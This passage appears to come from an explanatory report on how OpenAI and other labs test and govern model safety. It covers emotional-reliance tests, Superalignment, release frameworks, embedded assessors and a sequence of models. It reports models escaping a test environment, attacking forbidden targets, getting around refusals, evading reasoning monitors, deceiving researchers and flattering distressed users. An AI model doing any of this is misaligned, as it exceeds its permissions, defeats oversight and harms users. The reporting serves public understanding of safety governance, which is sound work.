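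On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it than lighter users, and socialized less.

That last pattern, which critics of chatbots cite most often, is weaker than it sounds. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socializing, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people. Participants also chose how much time to spend beyond a set minimum, and those who socialized less at the start tended to use ChatGPT a little more, so some of the effect may run the other way.

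In the experiment on voices and topics, people who used either the engaging or the neutral voice finished less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, for the same amount of use, but Fang and colleagues found that these advantages faded among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who conversed freely. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but its users didn't clearly express more in return.

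Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The trial therefore can't show much about the users most people worry about, those who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

### Eleven months to a standard test

These results can't serve as a release test on their own, because the clearest pattern concerned how long people used ChatGPT, and a release test has to evaluate what the model writes. Somebody must decide which replies encourage dependence, and the same warm reply may help one person through a bad night but keep another from calling a friend. Phang and colleagues left open whether any test based on individual conversations could predict the effect on users months later.

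In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance and mirroring was not yet part of its deployment process. This was partly excusable because the two papers had come out only weeks earlier. But the survey dated from November 2024, and the researchers already had 25 working classifiers, six of which checked the assistant's own messages for mirroring and other behaviors. Running those six on each new model would have provided at least a crude test.

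OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, still without a test for emotional reliance. It added one in October, 11 months after the survey and two months after the Raine family sued. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision more than the research did.

OpenAI says it built the test by first mapping the kinds of harm, then measuring them, checking its definitions with outside clinicians, retraining the model and measuring again. The resulting guide separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. The study had left this question open, and OpenAI and the clinicians answered it by deciding which replies were bad. A model can therefore pass by avoiding those replies, even if its users remain just as dependent.

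According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model would have scored 0.507 on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, with about half its replies acceptable. An update on October 3 raised the score to 0.976. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about emotional reliance, a smaller gain, though against a different model.

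GPT-5.1 followed in November, after emotional reliance had joined the standard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Emotional reliance | Delusions, psychosis and mania |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.688 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.883 |
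| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | 0.684 |

Both new models did worse on emotional reliance than the ones they replaced, and OpenAI released both. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the model OpenAI advertised as warmer, the share of unacceptable replies on these hard cases rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline for Instant, though with low statistical confidence, and showed a clear improvement for Thinking. OpenAI called the declines slight and promised to investigate further.

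OpenAI may have been right to release GPT-5.1. It had picked test conversations that earlier models handled badly, and Instant was still far better than the version people had been using in August. But the addendum gives no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether 0.945 was comfortably good enough, or whether any score would have stopped the launch. The research had reached the third step, routine measurement, but no fourth step is visible.

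The measurement was also still changing. The same August model scored 0.507 in the October document and 0.688 in the November one, apparently because OpenAI had altered the test or its grading within two weeks. Such changes are normal for a new test, but they make a fixed threshold hard to defend.

By September 2026 the test was considerably harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations in which simulated users react to what the model writes. Graders check every reply, whereas the standard tests checked only the last one. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

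### Superalignment

OpenAI's best-known alignment group worked on a problem much further from ChatGPT. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

The team argued that training assistants on human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and that people won't be able to judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. It therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people evaluate that work. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

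Superalignment was never meant to be responsible for what ChatGPT told a lonely user. OpenAI wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, and it listed "addiction and overreliance" among the risks covered by that existing work.

When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, most of its previous alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That earlier team had worked on training models with human feedback and was the group closest to the behavior of existing assistants. If those assistants lost expertise because of Superalignment, some of the loss may have come when OpenAI founded the team rather than when it closed the team.

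### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialized chips, and large experiments require it.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that share. They said its budget was much smaller and was reviewed every quarter, and that executives routinely rejected requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

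One of these people said that nobody had defined the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until a large final allocation. Even on a generous reading, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year after that, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

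Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares that OpenAI could take back from critics. Some may also have resented how the team was treated, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike had already written publicly that it sometimes struggled to get enough. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

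Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model, emphasizing rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theorizing about how to control future models to testing the ones under development.

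OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining employees within the company. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of its post-training work, took charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic, a competitor, that August. Leike had already gone there in May to continue the same kind of work.

### What OpenAI lost with the team

Dissolving the team was a loss for work on future systems. OpenAI gave up a dedicated group with a plan and a deadline, along with the co-leader who, by Kahn's account, had been the only one with enough standing to win arguments about chips. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising machines more capable than they are. One source told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas. Other people at OpenAI and elsewhere have worked on these questions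 since, but the team's program was planned for four years and ended after ten months, so most of it was never carried out.

It is much harder to show that closing Superalignment harmed the assistant people were already using. Nobody on the team had the job of approving ChatGPT updates, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI dropped a release test when the team closed. The man who had not slept for a week would probably have received the same reply if the team had still existed.

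Dissolving Superalignment may have done indirect harm. Flattery that people reward is a small, present-day version of the problem the team was founded to solve, and better methods for helping people judge answers might have exposed that flattery. OpenAI also lost senior researchers who could have objected to a launch and expected to be heard. Both points are plausible, but neither shows that the April 2025 release would have gone differently.

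In principle, the approach Altman and Brockman described suits an assistant's current faults better than Superalignment did. Rigorous testing of each new model would have caught the flattery if the tests had covered it. Eleven months after their reply, the tests still didn't cover it.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

People often group two later closures at OpenAI with Superalignment's, although those teams did a different job. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving, partly to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI spread the team's staff among other groups, and Brundage arranged for some of its projects to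 go to a new team called Mission Alignment.

Altman had announced that team the month before, with Joshua Achiam as its head. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it too and moved its seven employees to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist." Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness therefore lost its team twice in about 16 months.

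The name Mission Alignment has caused confusion, because the team's job was to align the company with its mission. Altman announced that Achiam would work across OpenAI to get its parts, including its culture, into shape for that mission. A separate team, Alignment Science, does research on aligning OpenAI's models. A report that OpenAI closed its alignment research team in early 2026 has mixed up the two teams.

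Neither closure is known to have removed a training method or a test. The teams' staff could raise questions that a test can't answer, such as whether a company with OpenAI's mission should judge an update by how often users return. Such questions matter for sycophancy, but a team of seven advisers could lose the argument as easily as Microsoft's ethicists did.

### From research to product models in 2026

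Google DeepMind has had alignment research and product safety under one leader. In August 2024, its safety staff described an organization headed by Anca Dragan. It included one team working on aligning much more capable future systems and another, Gemini Safety, that did safety training for Google's current models. Findings could pass between the teams without a negotiation between departments. Google may have changed this since, and the arrangement didn't by itself give Dragan the power to stop a launch.

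One of the best-documented cases of a finding reaching a product at Anthropic began with the Societal Impacts team. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude flattered people in 18% of conversations in which they argued with it, compared with 9% otherwise. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan sounds like the right call, which is very close to what the sister complained about.

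Within one generation of models, the researchers turned the finding into training data and an evaluation. For the training data, they wrote artificial conversations that put the same kinds of pressure on the model. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. For the evaluation, they had new models continue real conversations in which an older Claude had already been flattering. This is a hard test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

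It is less clear how bad a score has to be before Anthropic acts. When Anthropic ran a similar test in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected its course in only 10% of conversations, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that users could experience this as excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus. Opus did very well on another sycophancy test, so the choice may have been sensible. But a company can't decide from evaluation scores alone how much flattery to accept in exchange for warmth.

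Anthropic's broader check is an automated audit in which one model acts out a troubling scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grades the replies. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior on this audit. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that result, which also confirms that a somewhat worse score doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release.

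Both companies now run alignment tests much earlier than OpenAI brought in its Model Behavior team in 2025. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before employees began using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company came to a similar practice after staff tried out a model built for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. By September, it required GPT-6 Astra to go through alignment evaluations that could block even internal use.

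After earlier models misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tested Astra by giving it extremely difficult hacking exercises with an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the models met a warning or were refused access during ordinary office work. Sol tried to get around these barriers 64% of the time and Astra 19%. That is a large improvement, but developers should decide in advance what rate is low enough for a product.

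The scores may also make Astra look better behaved than it is. In simulated coding work, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found such signs in about half of its samples when Astra reasoned at the highest setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond its assignment to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs with an explicit ban. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would behave the same way in a real one.

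## Who can stop a release

Test results like Astra's stop a release only if someone with enough authority acts on them. For the most dangerous abilities of OpenAI's models, the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, sets out what staff must test, who reviews the results and who decides whether to release the model.

### From a test result to a decision

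The framework covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level opens a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

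A release then goes through five stages:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They try to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of it, so they use a version that almost never refuses a request.
2. They send the results, in a Capabilities Report, to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper research, such as testing by human experts.
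3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes how the model could cause severe harm, which protections would prevent that, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger protections or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk.

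A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The advisory group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's leaders may decide without it. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The same leaders appoint its chair and members, who serve for a year at a time. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. A member who opposed the release of a valuable model could therefore be overruled and lose their seat some months later.

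Still, overruling the group would be awkward, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendations. The framework also makes it clear that the chief executive is responsible for the decision, so critics know whom to address.

The board may now see less than OpenAI originally planned. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the 2023 version, which called for the advisory group to send every report to the company's leaders and the board at the same time. In the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports. Directors who have to ask for a report could miss a problem that nobody mentioned to them, because they would need to suspect something before asking.

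In practice, the committee may get more than this minimum. In September 2024 OpenAI promised to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and said the committee and the full board could delay a launch. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the committee oversees major releases. It isn't publicly known whether the board has ever reversed a decision to launch.

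OpenAI may also relax its protections if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. The policy has some logic, since holding a model back protects fewer people once a similar one is available. But it also gives executives a justification for releasing a model when they are already under the most pressure to do so.

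The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is dated April 15, ten days before the company finished releasing HH, the version of GPT-4o that flattered people. The framework covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but HH mainly changed how the model talked to people. OpenAI therefore had a named decision-maker for a model that might help build a weapon, but had not publicly identified one for HH.

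### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dealt with similar catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Before the company proceeded, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may have to ask for the evidence.

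The officer wasn't independent of research, however. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so one of the two people who could stop a model also helped lead the work that produced it.

The policy originally committed Anthropic to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. OpenAI's clause about competitors rests on similar reasoning.

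Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council to review the company's plan when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. If the model reached that level, the company could make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. A committee can bring together more kinds of expertise than a single executive, but outsiders will find it harder to learn who made a bad decision, and each member can blame the others.

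### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She became vice president of research and safety, a new position under Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work had covered alignment and the Preparedness Framework's evaluations. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. WIRED first reported the changes on July 10, and The Next Web summarized them in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

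Under the framework, the leader of the safety organization oversees the whole process with the advisory group. After July, that leader reported to people who were also responsible for producing better models, which gave critics of the merger reason to worry about releases.

OpenAI was losing experienced people as well. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, formerly head of Mission Alignment, had also left by August. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites an unnamed source who described the wider round of executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. WIRED described a messy reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models. Both accounts may be true, and either way OpenAI was replacing the people who knew how to win an argument about a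 launch just as the models became more dangerous.

If Chen is right about early involvement, safety staff should find faults while a model is still in training and there is time to correct them. His critics' case for independence implies that safety staff will lose arguments when stopping would be expensive, and OpenAI soon faced decisions of that kind.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

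In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, though it was disputed whether the company still had such a team. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper's account, as summarized in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the work passed to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining ahead of its expected stock market listing.

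OpenAI rejected the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

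Much of the disagreement is about whether several specialists with the same boss still count as a team. Neither side disputes that senior staff divide the work by subject. OpenAI's denial also did not contradict the report that Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

It matters more whether anyone combines the specialists' findings. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. According to OpenAI, Jain is in a position to notice this, and the advisory group also reviews the reports. TNW argued that no single team now had a complete view. Both accounts could be accurate if Jain has the authority to combine the findings but little time to do so alongside other responsibilities in safety systems.

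TNW also gave two arguments for the change. A central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better. Microsoft had made a similar argument when it moved ethics work into its product teams.

The written release procedure stayed in place through these changes because it no longer depended on the team. In 2023 OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations and writing the reports. The decision-making rules in the 2025 framework don't assign the team a role by name. OpenAI could therefore reorganize the team without breaking them, but an outsider can't tell from the rules who writes the reports now.

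### The August slowdown

On the night of August 6, less than four weeks after news of the merger, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

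The slowdown went beyond Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

The monitoring came with a rule for pausing work. If software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Each team might wait for the others to act, but the rule still calls for a pause if none of them shows the alarm is false. By contrast, leadership can go ahead with a release even if the advisory group hasn't made up its mind.

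The events of August support Chen's argument fairly well. OpenAI interrupted training well before any launch, even though this was a real setback. A safety team that saw only finished models would have been too late, since a model this capable of hacking can do damage from inside the company. OpenAI already had proof of this, having disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face.

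But the merger may have had little to do with the slowdown. The framework had required protections during the development of Critical models since at least April 2025, under the old structure. The Hugging Face incident had also put the company under outside pressure, and House Democrats had written to demand answers. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision.

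That month Anthropic, by contrast, argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The companies had different models, incidents and rules, so comparing them can't show how organizational structure affected their decisions.

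Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than delay for a fixed period. In Astra's case, this took under a month. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model was its first at the Critical level, and released it two days later.

The decision to release came quickly, given that the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified them when it published the framework. It continued whatever work on Astra met its new security rules while it strengthened its protections, and by September 3 it had judged them good enough for a release.

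OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, partly supports that judgment. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behavior about half as often in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehavior, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection. An adviser could reasonably have asked for more time, and the chief executive could have released Astra anyway.

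### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

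OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release its newest AI model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributed the explanation to Jain, who said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

This was plainly assistant misbehavior, and a finding about it led, unusually, to a decision not to launch. Earlier in September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had described the company's new alignment tests before wider internal use as a "mandatory" gate. Jain, whose teams were now part of research, also answered publicly for the result. The Model Behavior team had no failed test to cite when it objected to HH in April 2025.

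This case counts against keeping safety separate from research, because the safety staff worked inside research and a major product was still shelved. But GPT-6.1 was easier to stop than HH would have been. Users liked HH, whereas businesses would soon have complained about an agent that deceived them and used their apps without permission. Shelving GPT-6.1 was costly, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

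The two cases are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, that a safety team inside research can't stop anything expensive. But they don't show that the merger made it easier to stop a release. A separate safety department might also have halted both models, perhaps sooner, or it might have learned of the faults later. Outsiders also hear mainly about the launches OpenAI stops, and seldom about the ones where safety staff objected and were overruled.

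The blocking test probably mattered more than the reporting line. An executive can easily dismiss a tester's unease, but it is harder to justify releasing a model that has failed a test the company called mandatory. This protection covers only the behavior that the test measures.

On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term goal is a safety case like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power, which is a complete argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the 30-minute rule already does. OpenAI admitted that such arguments would be hard to make rigorous for AI, and was still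 working on a framework for them.

### Outside assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun giving outsiders internal access to examine their work. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

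Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such authority.

OpenAI announced a pilot on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with four groups: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Each group has an agreed scope within alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site workplace, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

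Having assessors work inside a developer improves on the outside testing in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI arranges when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". These assessors don't have to wait for an invitation to look at the next model, and may notice a problem months before launch.

The assessors' main power is publicity. An executive who expects a critical report may hesitate to launch, but there is much less pressure if the report won't come out until long after the launch. The assessors' influence also depends on the agreed scope. An assessor could reasonably treat flattery of people in distress as an alignment problem, but would have to fit it in alongside hacking and deception, which everybody involved is likely to consider more urgent.

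Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in September that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks. He called for mandatory national requirements and independent verification. Without them, assessors keep their access only as long as the companies they assess allow it.

### The October dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them, and OpenAI had recently given its employees reason to be careful. On October 9, it announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

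OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

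The public accounts don't settle who is right, because that depends on what information the researchers shared, who received it and which rules applied. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details of models that can break into well-protected systems, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to disclose them. But a company that hires people to work with an outside evaluator needs to tell them clearly what they may discuss.

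The firings could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was justified. A researcher who doubts that the next model is ready may now hesitate to tell an assessor, especially without knowing exactly what the three did wrong. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can instead formally report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how OpenAI is applying it. But a researcher worried about a model that flatters lonely people would have trouble describing that as a violation, because the framework doesn't cover such behavior.

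METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors less than six weeks after the dismissals. The new program's protocols include a section on discussions with employees. If that section states plainly what staff may tell an assessor, the next researcher with doubts about a launch can raise them with METR without guessing what is allowed.

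## Which failures lose an owner

An assessor who hears such a doubt still needs somebody inside the company who can act on it. That person is clearly the chief executive at OpenAI when a model might help build a weapon, but an outsider can't tell who it is when a model flatters a man who has not slept for a week. A failure like this can lose its owner in three ways.

Sometimes no team looks for the failure. When OpenAI's software flagged Adam Raine's messages, the company's investigators were not searching for people in distress, so apparently no one was responsible for following up on the flags.

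Sometimes a team sees the failure but lacks the means to fix it. This happened to Microsoft's ethics staff when they wrote the Bing memo, and to OpenAI's Model Behavior team before the sycophantic April 2025 release.

A failure can also lack an owner when several teams can each fix part of it but none is responsible for fixing all of it. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot standards, and each could assume that another had considered them as a whole. People inside a company may find this kind of failure the hardest to notice, because every team is working on the problem and can report progress.

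A company that solves one of these problems can run into another. OpenAI had nobody testing new models for emotional reliance until October 2025. It then added a test but published no score at which anyone would have to act.

### How persuasion lost its place

In December 2023, persuasion had something close to an owner at OpenAI. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made it one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The Preparedness team had to test for it and place each model on a scale. The company's rules for release and development depended on the model's level once its safeguards were in place:

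| Level | How persuasive the model's output could be | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Release |
| High | Like a person who can change opinion across a whole country | Further development only |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither |

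OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and would have had trouble proving that a model had reached the High level. But someone had to check, and a bad enough result would have stopped a release.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion out of its new research categories, which cover dangers that need more study before OpenAI can track them properly. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that the removal was the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered the category one of the best parts of the first version, partly because other developers' frameworks lacked it.

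OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. Persuasion probably failed on severity, because the framework counts only mass casualties or enormous economic damage as severe harm. It may also have failed on novelty and speed, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

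These criteria are reasonable for a policy about catastrophes, but they exclude nearly everything in the sister's complaint. Flattery harms people gradually and one at a time, and human flatterers were doing this long before 2021. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers less severe harms, so whether anyone owns this one depends largely on who took over persuasion.

Outside experts disagreed about the change. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher at another organization, who was not authorized to speak publicly, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and much vaguer than the risk of a chemical or biological attack. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat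 persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or might fold it into its existing guidelines. The new arrangement had no obvious owner, since even a specialist in AI policy couldn't tell which of these OpenAI intended.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators. Manipulation stayed out of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

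It also came back in a weaker form. OpenAI's new framework has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so young, although it had published four levels and a release limit for persuasion two and a half years earlier. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

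In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own, drawing on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. This weakens the argument that the subject is too vague for such a policy. But Google DeepMind was also concerned with harm at a severe scale, so the change would not necessarily help in a case involving one man and his sister.

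### A model that manipulates its own user

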